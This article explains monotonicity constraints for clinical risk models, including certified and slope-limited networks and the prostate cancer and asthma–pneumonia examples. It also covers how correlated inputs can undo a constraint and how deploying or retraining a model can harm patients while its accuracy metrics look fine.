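$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in S} x_i$$

At its steepest, $g$ falls exactly as fast as the added term rises, so $f$ never falls. With $\lambda = 1$, the added term gives asthma a score of +1, which $g$ can lower at most to 0. For a final score of 0.61, $g$ would learn -0.39.

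The drawback is that $f$ cannot rise faster than $2\lambda$ in a constrained input, or change faster than $\lambda$ in any other, so the network cannot fit a steep risk curve if $\lambda$ is too small. The same limit prevents a small measurement error from changing the prediction much. The method needs almost no extra computation. Kitouni and colleagues originally developed the underlying slope-limited network to classify particle decays in real time for an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

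### Penalize violations, then certify

A developer can also train an ordinary network with a penalty for slopes in the wrong direction. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(f) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{i \in S} \max\Big(0, -\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual training error and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, they estimate the penalty from 1,024 randomly chosen points. A network with no violations at those points may still have some elsewhere, so the penalty by itself guarantees nothing.

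Simple plots are not a reliable check either. Liu and colleagues found a person in the COMPAS data whose score rose with each of the four constrained inputs when they varied them one at a time. Yet lowering several of them together raised the score. (In a GAM this could not happen, because the inputs don't interact.)

They therefore search for the lowest slope over the whole permitted range of inputs. In a ReLU network the slope depends only on which units are on. For the invented network with the weight of -0.2, the slope in asthma is

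$$0.5\,z_1 - 0.6\,z_2$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. In a patient who has asthma but is not breathing fast, only the unit with the negative weight is on, so the slope can be as low as -0.6 and the network fails. A search over on-off choices under linear conditions is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good software exists. If the lowest slope is zero or more, the network is certified monotone. If not, Liu and colleagues multiply the penalty by ten and train again.

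This approach allows a wider range of networks than a rule about the signs of weights. Suppose the unit with the negative weight came on only when the other one was on. With a weight of -0.1, the slope would be at least 0 when both are off and at least 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2 when both are on, so the network would pass. In one of the networks that Liu and colleagues certified, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from constrained inputs to the output had a negative product of weights.

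The search gets much harder as the network grows. With 100 units, it took less than four seconds on a computer with 48 processor cores, but Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical at around 1,000 units. For deep networks, they certify two layers at a time and penalize violations within each pair. This check is stricter than necessary, since a network can be monotone as a whole even if one of its parts is not. *SMiLE* (2025) continues the work on provable properties, covering robustness and fairness as well as monotonicity.

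### Correcting each prediction

Sivaraman and colleagues leave the trained network as it is and correct its output. When a patient comes in, a solver searches all versions of that patient with lower or equal values of the constrained inputs and returns the highest score among them:

$$f^{u}(x_S, x_R) = \max_{x'_S \le x_S} f(x'_S, x_R)$$

A patient with higher values has all the same versions and some more, so the maximum cannot be lower. In the invented example with the weight of -0.2, a patient with asthma and normal breathing scores -2.2. Without asthma, the same patient would score -2.0, so the corrected score is -2.0. Here, the correction has the same effect as recording that the patient does not have asthma.

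A lower version instead takes the smallest score among patients with equal or higher values. It would leave the asthmatic at -2.2 and reduce the score of the patient without asthma to -2.2. Both versions are monotone, but if the asthmatic's score was already too low, the lower version makes the other patient's score too low as well. Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever version fits the training data better, which is not necessarily the safer one.

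Violations are also used for training. The solver finds pairs of inputs whose predictions are in the wrong order, the developer adds them to the data with adjusted outcomes, and the network trains again. On average, this removed 62% of the violations in the test data. Retraining doesn't guarantee monotonicity, so it is combined with the correction at prediction time. Correcting a prediction took a few seconds, while searching the same network for its worst violation took 48 minutes.

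### Accuracy and scale

The newest large comparison is in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026). Their network, MKAN, puts an adjustable curve on every connection. Each piece of the curve is higher than the last by $e^{\omega}$, which is positive for any $\omega$ that training produces, so the curve always rises. The table combines their figures with those of Sartor and colleagues. COMPAS accuracy is the share of people for whom the model correctly predicted whether they would reoffend, and the heart column is the share of patients for whom it correctly predicted whether they had heart disease.

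| Method | Where monotonicity holds | Main cost | COMPAS | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep lattice network | Everywhere | Many parameters | 67.9% | 86% |
| Smoothed min-max network | Everywhere | Fixed structure | 69.5% | 88.5–91.3% |
| Three activations (Runje and Shankaranarayana) | Everywhere | Choosing the mixture | 69.2% | 89% |
| Weights of either sign (Sartor and colleagues) | Everywhere | Little | 69.5% | 94% |
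| Limited slope (Kitouni and colleagues) | Everywhere | A cap on steepness | 69.3% | 89.6% |
| MKAN (Krasnov and colleagues) | Everywhere | More parameters per connection | 69.6% | 89.6% |
| Penalty and certificate (Liu and colleagues) | In the range of inputs searched | Repeated training and a solver | 68.8% | – |
| Corrected predictions (Sivaraman and colleagues) | In the range of inputs searched | A solver for every prediction | – | 86% |

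The differences on COMPAS are too small to choose a method by. The gap between 69.2% and 69.6% is about five people in a test set of 1,235. Liu and colleagues reported 67.3% for a plain network with non-negative weights, while Sartor and colleagues got 69.3% from one with sigmoid units. These two versions of the simplest method differ from each other more than most of the newer methods do. The heart disease figures vary more, but some have error margins of several points.

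Networks that are monotone by construction scale better, because nobody has to search them for violations. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) used a new design of this kind to certify the safety of simulated systems, including a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. Because the systems were themselves monotone, checking a limited number of boundary cases was enough. For a hospital model with a few dozen inputs, any of these methods would probably be fast enough, although calling a solver for every patient adds a step that can fail.

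Krasnov and colleagues also prove that if a network's intermediate layer sorts cases into ball-shaped groups with $N$ smooth features, a monotone network can reproduce the same groups with at most $2N$. This works because any smooth curve is the sum of a rising part and a falling part. The network can store the rising part as one feature and the falling part, with its sign reversed, as another. The theorem guarantees only that such features exist, and it doesn't apply to the final risk score, which is a single number that has to rise with every constrained input.

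### What the guarantee covers

The approximation theorems apply only when the true function is monotone. If the true risk falls as an input rises, a network constrained to rise with that input cannot fit it, even with more layers or data. The guarantee also covers only the inputs that the expert has listed, so the model could still learn the asthma pattern through an unlisted input such as wheezing. The constraint sets only the direction of an effect, and the model still estimates its size from records in which the outcomes already reflect treatment.

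Sivaraman and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to impose monotonicity on a feature that should not have it, and that a monotone model may keep the biases of the original. Blood sodium, for example, should not be constrained this way because it is dangerous at both extremes. If an expert specified that more sodium never lowers the risk, the finished network would satisfy this constraint and pass every check described here, but it would rate patients with dangerously low sodium as being at no higher risk than otherwise identical patients with normal levels.

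## What a constraint does to accuracy and to a treatment effect

A monotone constraint usually reduces a model's accuracy only slightly if the experts have the direction right. The bigger problem for a hospital is that a constrained model's estimates of the risk patients would face without treatment can still be far off.

### The prostate cancer study

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 American prostate cancer patients to test constraints. The patients were diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 and had surgery or radiation. The models used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of the patients were.

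The team trained boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. To see what a model had learned about tumour stage, they gave every test patient the same stage, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each stage. Predicted survival should fall as the stage gets worse. Even with 68,345 training patients, it rose between some stages, and similar reversals appeared for two other measures of the cancer's severity. Some of these reversals were at values that few patients had, but others were at common values.

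Five clinicians then answered a survey about how an increase in each feature would affect survival if the other features stayed the same. When most of them agreed on a direction, the team discussed the feature with its main clinical collaborator. They settled on nine features for which an increase should never raise predicted survival: age, other illnesses, four measures of stage, PSA (a blood protein that often rises with prostate cancer), and two grades for how abnormal the cancer cells look.

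The AUC was 0.77 with or without the nine constraints. The team also trained both versions on smaller samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random samples of each size. The constraints improved the AUC at 100 and 200 patients and made no visible difference above that. When the team reversed all nine constraints, so that a more advanced cancer could never lower predicted survival, the model did significantly worse at every sample size. The nine features therefore affect accuracy, so their irrelevance can't explain why the original constraints didn't reduce it.

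AUC and average precision, the study's other measure of performance, depend only on how a model ranks patients, so a constraint could distort the predicted probabilities without changing either measure. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, tested constraints on five public datasets on loans and bankruptcies. On the largest, with 829,347 training loans and three constrained features, constraints lowered the AUC by about 0.1% of its value. On a set of 7,352 Polish companies, with 41 of 64 features constrained, the AUC fell by 2.4%, but the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, got 12.9% worse. The change in the Brier score matters to a doctor who reads the prediction as a probability.

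### Clinicians compare the models

Vallon's team also tested whether clinicians could tell a constrained model from an unconstrained one. Six clinicians looked at 36 patients each, 216 in all. For each patient, they saw two unlabelled bar charts, one per model, of the five features that most influenced the prediction, and chose the better prediction. The models were trained on samples of 400 patients, a size at which the two versions performed about equally well but behaved differently.

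The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), a range that includes the 50% expected by chance. They were about equally confident whichever model they picked. They chose the constrained model more often for patients where the two models differed more, and each additional unit of difference multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.34 (p = 0.031).

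Vallon and colleagues take this trend as first evidence that developers could one day use clinicians' preferences to train such models. That seems optimistic. If clinicians chose the constrained model less than half the time overall and more often when the difference was large, they must have tended to prefer the unconstrained model when the difference was small. The charts may partly explain this, because each described a single patient, and a reversal shows up only when one compares patients with different values. The study also can't show how much clinicians agree with each other, because only one clinician saw each patient.

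### Why a constraint can be free

Vallon and colleagues explain the equal accuracy by underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use this term for a training procedure that can return many different models with nearly the same test performance. In symbols, these models form the set

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R(f) \le \min_g R(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

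where $R(f)$ is the average error of model $f$ on new cases from the same source, and $\varepsilon$ is a difference too small to matter. Training returns one model from this set more or less arbitrarily. A constraint is free if at least one model in the set satisfies it. In the prostate study, some models in the set respected all nine constraints, but none respected the nine reversed ones.

D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate the problem with networks that predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Using records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, they trained 15 networks, with five random seeds for each of three designs. On ordinary test data, the networks scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure similar to average precision. The team then shifted the recorded time of day and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Predictions based on the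 patient's physiology should not have changed much, but the scores fell and varied more between networks. Two networks that differed only in their random seed each changed many decisions, mostly different ones.

They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the unwanted pattern improves predictions on the training data. Their examples include a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots, and the 2015 pneumonia study. The asthma association was in that study's records, so a model that fits them as well as possible has to use it, either directly or through other inputs. Underspecification gives no reason to expect that such a pattern can be removed without losing accuracy.

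### What equal accuracy leaves open

All the patients in the prostate study had surgery or radiation, and the team split them at random into training and test sets, so both sets reflect the same kind of care. An AUC of 0.77 measures how well a model ranks treated patients by survival. Nobody could use these records to check which model better predicts survival without treatment, and Vallon and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their survey asked clinicians about survival after treatment, which the models also predicted, so the clinicians and the models were answering the same question, unlike those in the pneumonia project.

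The invented example of 10,000 pneumonia patients shows how badly accuracy can mislead when the questions differ. With asthma as the only input, three sets of predictions would score as follows on the recorded deaths:

| Predictions | Asthma | No asthma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the records | 6.5% | 11.1% | 0.522 |
| Fitted with asthma constrained not to lower risk | 10.6% | 10.6% | 0.500 |
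| True untreated risk | 20% | 12% | 0.478 |

The correct untreated risks have an AUC below chance, because intensive care saved many of the patients whose untreated risk was highest. Anyone choosing among the three by AUC would pick the one that is most dangerous to use for admissions.

A common check on the direction of a constraint has the same weakness. Koklev reversed the constraints on the credit data, which lowered the AUC by an average of 8.6%, compared with 0.9% with the intended directions in the same software. Koklev treats the gap as evidence that the intended directions were right. That may be reasonable for loans. In the asthma example, however, requiring that asthma never lower the risk reduces the AUC by about 4%, while requiring that it never raise the risk doesn't reduce it. The check would therefore favor the second constraint, even though that direction gets asthmatics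 sent home.

### Forcing asthma not to lower risk

The 10.6% in the table comes from fitting the records as well as the constraint allows. Let $p_1$ be the predicted risk with asthma and $p_0$ the predicted risk without it. Training looks for the values that maximize the log-likelihood of the recorded deaths and survivals:

$$65\ln p_1 + 935\ln(1-p_1) + 999\ln p_0 + 8001\ln(1-p_0) \quad \text{subject to } p_1 \ge p_0$$

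Without the constraint, the best values for the two risks are 6.5% and 11.1%. The constraint rules these out, and the best remaining choice is to make the risks equal. Both then become (65 + 999)/10,000, or 10.64%, the same result as dropping the asthma feature and retraining.

This prediction is high enough to keep the asthmatics in hospital under the earlier rule of sending home everyone below 8%. But their untreated risk is 20%, almost twice the prediction. If the hospital reserved intensive care for patients with a predicted risk above 15%, none of the asthmatics would get it.

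Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2005), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, noticed the same flattening in their models. When the data contradict a constraint, the fitted probabilities no longer depend on the constrained input. They consider it debatable whether this is desirable, and add a margin that forces the input to have at least a minimum effect. In the asthma example, a margin of eight percentage points would give 18.3% with asthma and 10.3% without. This is much closer to the truth, but only because eight points is the true difference. A smaller gap would fit the records better whatever the margin is, so the fitted gap always equals the margin the developer chose. Setting a margin therefore amounts to editing the effect size by hand, and it needs the same justification.

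### When the sickest patients look safer

When a constraint changes the effect of a yes-or-no input, it can only flatten that effect to zero. With several levels of severity, it can also lower a risk estimate that was correct. Suppose five equal-sized groups are ordered from least to most severely ill, and doctors give an effective treatment only to groups 4 and 5. The log odds in the table are relative to group 1, whose risk of death is 10%.

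| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed log odds | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Observed risk | 10% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 16.8% | 11.9% |
| Log odds after isotonic regression | 0 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Risk after isotonic regression | 10% | 14.2% | 16.4% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Untreated log odds | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Untreated risk | 10% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 31.1% | 42.6% |

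Isotonic regression, the method behind GAM Changer's monotone tool, averages neighbouring groups whose values are in the wrong order. Group 3 is above group 4, so it replaces 0.9 and 0.6 with their average, 0.75. That is still above group 5's 0.2, so it averages all three: (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.57. Group 2 is below 0.57, so the procedure stops. Training with the constraint from the start would give nearly the same result, because the best monotone fit to these records pools the same three groups.

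The repair raises the sickest group's predicted risk from 11.9% to 16.4%, still far below its untreated risk of 42.6%. It also lowers group 3's predicted risk from 21.5% to 16.4%. Nobody in group 3 received the treatment, so 21.5% was the correct untreated risk. If the hospital treated everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, it would treat only group 3 using the unedited model and nobody using the repaired one. Groups 3, 4 and 5 all have untreated risks above 20%.

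There is something to say for the repair, however. Let $s_k$ be the observed log odds of group $k$, $t_k$ the repaired value, $u_k$ the untreated value and $n_k$ the number of patients. If the untreated values never fall from one group to the next, then

$$\sum_k n_k (t_k - u_k)^2 \le \sum_k n_k (s_k - u_k)^2$$

If an expert is right about the direction, isotonic regression can't increase the total squared error. In the example, with each group counted once, the error falls from 3.53 to 2.58. The guarantee doesn't extend to individual groups, and the error rises in group 3 while it falls in groups 4 and 5.

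A different repair would avoid that by giving each group the highest score found at its own level or below, as one of the neural network corrections in the previous section does. The scores would become 0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. This suits the example because treatment lowered the risk in the highest groups. If group 3's peak had been a fluke among a few patients, the same repair would have spread the error to every group above it. To choose between the two repairs, we need to know why the curve fell.

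### Getting around a constraint

A model can compensate for a constraint or a deletion by using related inputs, as the pneumonia model might use wheezing in place of asthma. In Garve's discussion thread *Monotone models*, on a GAM software library's website, Caruana describes an extreme case in which a dataset contains the same feature twice and nobody notices. If the developer constrains one copy, its curve looks perfectly monotone, but the model uses the other copy to undo the constraint. Caruana adds that this can happen with every learning method, and that complex datasets almost always contain many correlated features.

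For a less extreme case, suppose the records in the asthma example also show that 900 of the 1,000 asthmatics and 100 of the 9,000 others own an inhaler. Assume that inhaler ownership is unrelated to survival within each group. If the developer drops asthma and retrains, the model predicts a 7.0% risk for people with an inhaler and 11.0% for everyone else. Under the 8% threshold, 900 asthmatics would again go home. The predictions are the same if the developer keeps asthma as an input but constrains the model so that asthma can't lower the predicted risk.

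The AUC would be 0.519, only slightly below the original 0.522. If accuracy barely changes after someone removes a strong association, the model may have recovered it from other inputs. This is a second reason why a constraint might seem not to reduce accuracy, and it is much more worrying than underspecification.

Neural networks are good at such reconstruction. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018), in *RIDDLE*, used deep networks to fill in missing race and ethnicity from patients' disease histories, and the networks did this more accurately than logistic regression or boosted trees. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* shows that networks can easily learn to recognize self-reported race from medical images. A hospital that deletes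 the race field therefore can't assume that its network no longer uses race. The models in these studies were trained to recover the missing information, so the results show that it is available, but not that a network trained to predict death would use it.

The kidney study may contain an example. D'Amour and colleagues trained one network without the time of day, and it performed as well as the original on ordinary test data. They take this as a sign that developers can remove the network's reliance on hospital routine without hurting performance. But they also note that staff usually order a broad set of blood tests in the morning and a narrower set at other times for patients who need close monitoring, so a network could probably infer the time from which tests were ordered. To find out, someone would have to repeat the experiment that altered the blood-test orders, this time on the new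 network.

For GAMs, InterpretML's documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* generally recommends making a curve monotone after training, when the other curves are fixed and can't compensate. Several users in Garve's thread objected that this only changes the model's output, and that the model would be more accurate if it learned under the constraint. Caruana agreed that constraints during training are best for users who need every feature to be monotone, as some in regulated industries do.

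Editing one feature's curve after training also leaves in place what the curves of correlated features have learned. Garve trained a GAM on data with a duplicated column, and the model divided the effect equally between the copies. If a model divided the asthma weight of -0.585 this way, deleting one copy would leave about -0.29 in the other. InterpretML's tool also leaves terms for pairs of inputs unchanged, so asthma could still lower the predicted risk through a term for asthma and age. The person editing therefore has to check the related curves and pair terms too. Constraining a whole group of related features, as Vallon and colleagues did with the measures of cancer severity, gives a model fewer ways to learn the same association through other features.

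### Noise and treatment effects

Constraints are most useful for correcting errors caused by chance. Suppose the true risks in two severity groups are 12% and 14%. With 100 patients in each group, the observed rates would be in the wrong order about one time in three. With 10,000 in each, this would almost never happen. An expert who knows the right order supplies information that a small dataset lacks, which is presumably why the constraints in the prostate study helped with samples of 100 and 200 patients. Altendorf and colleagues trained models on between 1 and 50 examples from five public datasets and saw the clearest benefit with fewer than ten examples.

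On one dataset, of 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer, Altendorf and colleagues' constrained model did worse than predicting the most common outcome for everyone. They had expected survival to fall with age, but the records showed high survival among older patients too. They concluded that their assumptions about the data were wrong.

The pneumonia model's drop in risk after age 100 is a better candidate for a constraint. Few patients are that old, and pneumonia is unlikely to become less dangerous at 101. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) enforces monotonicity to repair this part of the curve.

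A reversal that arose by chance fades as the data grow, but one caused by treatment persists, as when asthmatics die less often because they receive intensive care. A developer can therefore retrain an unconstrained model on increasingly large samples and see whether the reversal shrinks. If it persists, the developer should look for a cause, such as treatment or the way staff recorded the data, before imposing a constraint. In the prostate study, the average gap between the constrained and unconstrained predictions shrank at first and then levelled off. Some of the reversals may therefore be more than noise, although they can't matter much to the ranking of patients, since the AUC stayed the same.

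Constraints can still be useful where treatment distorts the records, if the developer first changes the model to estimate untreated risk. Such estimates often depend on very few patients, because doctors treat most of those in danger. If only 20 asthmatics in the invented example had gone without intensive care, their death rate would have fallen below the 12% rate among other untreated patients by chance about one time in five. Requiring that asthma never lower the untreated risk would correct the estimates in those cases.

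## What happens to patients when the model guides treatment

When a hospital starts using a risk model, it changes who gets treated and therefore who dies. The model's accuracy on past records doesn't show whether this change is for the better, because that depends on how much each patient gains from treatment. A very accurate model can therefore make care worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that accuracy checks after deployment can also miss the harm.

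### Harmful and self-fulfilling models

In their setting, a model $f$ predicts the probability of an outcome, and the hospital treats everyone whose prediction is above a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\pi_f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) > \lambda \\ 0 & \text{if } f(x) \le \lambda \end{cases}$$

Here 1 means treatment, 0 means no treatment, and $\pi_0$ is the policy before the model. If the outcome is bad, such as a heart attack, the hospital treats patients at high risk. If the outcome is good, such as survival, the hospital treats patients likely to do well, as it might when treatment is scarce or has serious side effects.

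A model is harmful for a group of patients if their outcomes are worse under $\pi_f$ than under $\pi_0$. It is self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high under the new policy as under the old one:

$$\mathrm{AUC}(\pi_f) \ge \mathrm{AUC}(\pi_0)$$

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a cancer centre that offers radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to keep treating those with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now gives it to patients who don't benefit instead of those who would.

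Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast tumours. With radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast tumours survive six months. Without it, 60 and 25 do. When a model has only one yes-or-no input, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors it rated likely to survive and the share of deaths it rated unlikely to survive. Before deployment, when all the patients receive radiotherapy, these shares are 60 of 100 and 60 of 100, so the AUC is 0.60. After deployment, when patients with fast tumours no longer receive it, the shares are 60 of 85 and 75 of 115, so the AUC rises to 0.68 even though 15 more patients have died.

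### What the theorem says

The theorem covers a model with one yes-or-no input. It assumes that the old policy treated everyone or no one, that the new policy treats one group and not the other, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling.

The reason is that treatment changes for only one of the two groups. If the AUC rises, the gap between the groups has widened, so either the group that was doing better has improved or the other has got worse. Knowing the old policy tells us which group changed:

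| Patients the model selects for treatment | Treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The model's AUC on historical data appears nowhere in these conditions, so a high score there offers no protection.

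Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated results for a grid of hypothetical settings to see whether harmful cases need extreme numbers. The settings, listed in the appendix to their 2023 preprint, had odds ratios of 1.1 to 2.5 for the input and treatments that multiplied the odds of the outcome by 0.4 to 2.5. Harmful self-fulfilling models occurred at ordinary treatment effects, including some where the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Such models therefore don't require unusual circumstances, but these calculations don't show how many hospitals have one.

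The main limitation is the assumption that the old policy treated everyone or no one. Doctors rarely do either, and in the invented pneumonia example they sent 90% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients to intensive care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such mixed policies to future work, and recommend the table only for checking whether a hospital has already done harm.

### A model that stays calibrated

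A model is calibrated if, among patients given a 10% risk, 10% have the outcome. It seems natural to want this both before and after deployment. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both times has made no difference to outcomes. The proof uses this identity:

$$\mu_f(x) - \mu_0(x) = \big(\pi_f(x) - \pi_0(x)\big)\big(p_1(x) - p_0(x)\big)$$

Here $\mu_0(x)$ and $\mu_f(x)$ are a group's observed risks before and after deployment, and $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ are its risks with and without treatment. A model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated only if the left side is zero for each group, which means that either the group's treatment hasn't changed or the treatment has no effect.

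The identity also holds when $\pi$ is the share of patients treated. If the hospital in the pneumonia example stopped sending asthmatics to intensive care, their risk would rise from 6.5% to 20%, a change of (0 − 0.9) × (0.05 − 0.20) = 0.135, or 13.5 percentage points.

The result is less strict when the model has many inputs. If two groups of patients receive the same prediction and one gains what the other loses, the model stays calibrated even though the change in treatment policy harms some patients. The theorem also does not rule out using calibrated models for other purposes, such as telling patients what to expect.

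### Who gets the 1,800 places

In the invented example, the hospital has 1,800 intensive care places for 10,000 patients. With no intensive care at all, 200 asthmatics and 1,080 others would die. A place saves 0.15 lives on average if it goes to an asthmatic (20% minus 5%) and 0.09 if it goes to someone else (12% minus 3%). If $a$ asthmatics get a place, the number of deaths is

$$1{,}280 - 0.15a - 0.09(1{,}800 - a) = 1{,}118 - 0.06a$$

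| Who decides | Asthmatics in intensive care | Others in intensive care | Deaths with asthma | Other deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as now | 900 | 900 | 65 | 999 | 1,064 |
| Unedited model | 0 | 1,800 | 200 | 918 | 1,118 |
| Model with the asthma term set to zero | 180 | 1,620 | 173 | 934 | 1,107 |
| Ranking by untreated risk | 1,000 | 800 | 50 | 1,008 | 1,058 |

The unedited model predicts a higher risk for patients without asthma (11.1%) than for asthmatics (6.5%), so patients without asthma get every place. Moving 900 places away from asthmatics causes 135 deaths among asthmatics and prevents 81 among the other patients, a net increase of 54 deaths.

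With the asthma term set to zero, everyone has the same predicted risk, so the hospital in effect assigns places at random, and 18% of each group gets one. The edit saves 11 lives compared with the unedited model, but 43 more patients die than with no model. The doctors had acted on their knowledge that asthma was dangerous, which the edited model leaves out.

A monotone constraint gives the same result as deletion, because it also leaves the two risks equal. Redrawing the curve so that asthmatics' risk is even slightly above the others' works much better, because all 1,000 asthmatics then get a place and deaths fall to 1,058. For this decision, the expert needs to be right only about which group has the higher risk.

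The example understates the edited model's potential, because a real model has dozens of other inputs and may weigh age or blood pressure better than doctors do. That could more than make up for what it loses on asthma. Doctors might also break ties by their own judgment instead of at random. If they favoured asthmatics as they do now, deaths would return to 1,064.

### When the sickest patients gain least

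Ranking by untreated risk gives the fewest deaths here because the patients at higher risk also gain more from a place, but higher-risk patients need not gain more. Suppose intensive care reduced the asthmatics' risk only from 20% to 15%. A place would then save 0.05 lives if it went to an asthmatic and still 0.09 if it went to someone else. Ranking by untreated risk would lead to 150 + 1,008 = 1,158 deaths, while giving every place to the others would lead to 1,118. The hospital needs to know the benefit of treatment, which is the difference between a patient's risk with and without intensive care.

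Britain's liver transplant service has ranked most patients by benefit since 2018. According to AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the algorithm predicts how long each patient on the waiting list would live with the available liver and how long without a transplant. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to regional centres, which chose patients by need. They simulated who would have received livers if the service had ranked patients by survival on the list, by survival after a transplant, or by a score combining the two. Their simulation makes the same kind of comparison as the table above, using real records that the models had not been trained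 on.

Specialists still disagreed with the score when its target was benefit. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* reports that in its first three years the score rarely allocated livers to patients with liver cancer. A benefit score depends on two predictions, and either can contain an association like the asthma one, so experts still have to check how the score affects particular groups.

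### What monitoring would show

If the hospital in the pneumonia example let the unedited model fill its intensive care places, 20% of the asthmatics and 10.2% of the others would die. The model would still predict a lower risk of death for asthmatics, so its AUC would drop from 0.522 to 0.456, which is worse than chance. The model is harmful but not self-fulfilling by van Amsterdam and colleagues' definition, and anyone monitoring the AUC would notice the drop.

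The usual response is to retrain on recent data. The new model would learn that asthma is dangerous, and the hospital would send every asthmatic to intensive care, which is the best policy. But asthmatics would then die at a rate of only 5%, so the next retraining would bring back the original mistake.

| Model in use | Predicted risk with asthma | Predicted risk without | AUC on its training data | AUC in use | Deaths |
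|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% | 11.1% | 0.522 | 0.456 | 1,118 |
| Retrained once | 20% | 10.2% | 0.544 | 0.471 | 1,058 |
| Retrained twice | 5% | 11.2% | 0.529 | 0.456 | 1,118 |

The hospital would alternate between the best policy and the worst, and deaths would average 1,088, 24 more than with no model. The AUC falls by about the same amount each time, whether the model has just caused 54 extra deaths or prevented 60.

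Liley, Emerson and colleagues prove in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) that this can happen quite generally. A higher score prompts more treatment, which lowers the risk that the next model learns. Each estimate is therefore a decreasing function $h$ of the last one, $\rho_{e+1} = h(\rho_e)$. The estimate would stay the same at exactly one value. If the slope of $h$ at that value is -1 or below, the estimates end up alternating between two other values, unless they start exactly there.

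Suppose the hospital had no fixed number of intensive care places and admitted asthmatics in proportion to their predicted risk. If it admits 4% of them for each percentage point of risk, the slope is -0.6, and the estimates go from 6.5% to 16.1%, then 10.3%, and eventually settle at 12.5%. If it admits 8% for each point, until all of them are admitted, the slope is -1.2, and the estimates eventually alternate between 5% and 14%. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that the standard proofs of convergence also require the data to respond only weakly to changes in the model.

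The stable prediction of 12.5% is accurate when the hospital acts on it, but an asthmatic's untreated risk is still 20%. Liley and colleagues show that repeated retraining generally doesn't minimize bad outcomes, even when it converges.

When a hospital reserves treatment for patients likely to do well, retraining reinforces the model's error instead of reversing it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. They don't get ECMO and die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar case in which doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts death. *Artificial intelligence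 and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

### Retraining in practice

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions. After one retraining, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly rates as low risk. Using one model can also corrupt the data for another. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury.

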